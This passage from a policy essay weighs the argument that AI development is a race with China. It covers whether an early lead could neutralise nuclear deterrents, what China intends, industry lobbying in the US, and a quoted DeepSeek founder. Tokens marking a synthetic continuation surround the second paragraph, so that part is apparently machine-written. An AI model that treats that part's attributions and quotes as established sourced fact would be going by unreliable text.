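The objection is strongest if the first country to develop advanced AI would gain permanent dominance, since even a small risk of being overtaken would then be serious. Nobody has data on whether it would. Rendall and colleagues describe a disagreement among analysts. Some think advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, and so disable its nuclear deterrent. Others expect countermeasures to work or spies to erase any lead quickly.

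China's intentions are also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that its government is racing to superintelligence. They also note that much of the American lobbying about a race comes from the technology industry, which gains from lighter regulation. But China could overtake a slower United States without planning to. In the blog post that Zhang quotes, Liu writes that if he delayed DeepSeek's training, "other companies' models would develop all the same", so he has no choice but to join the race.
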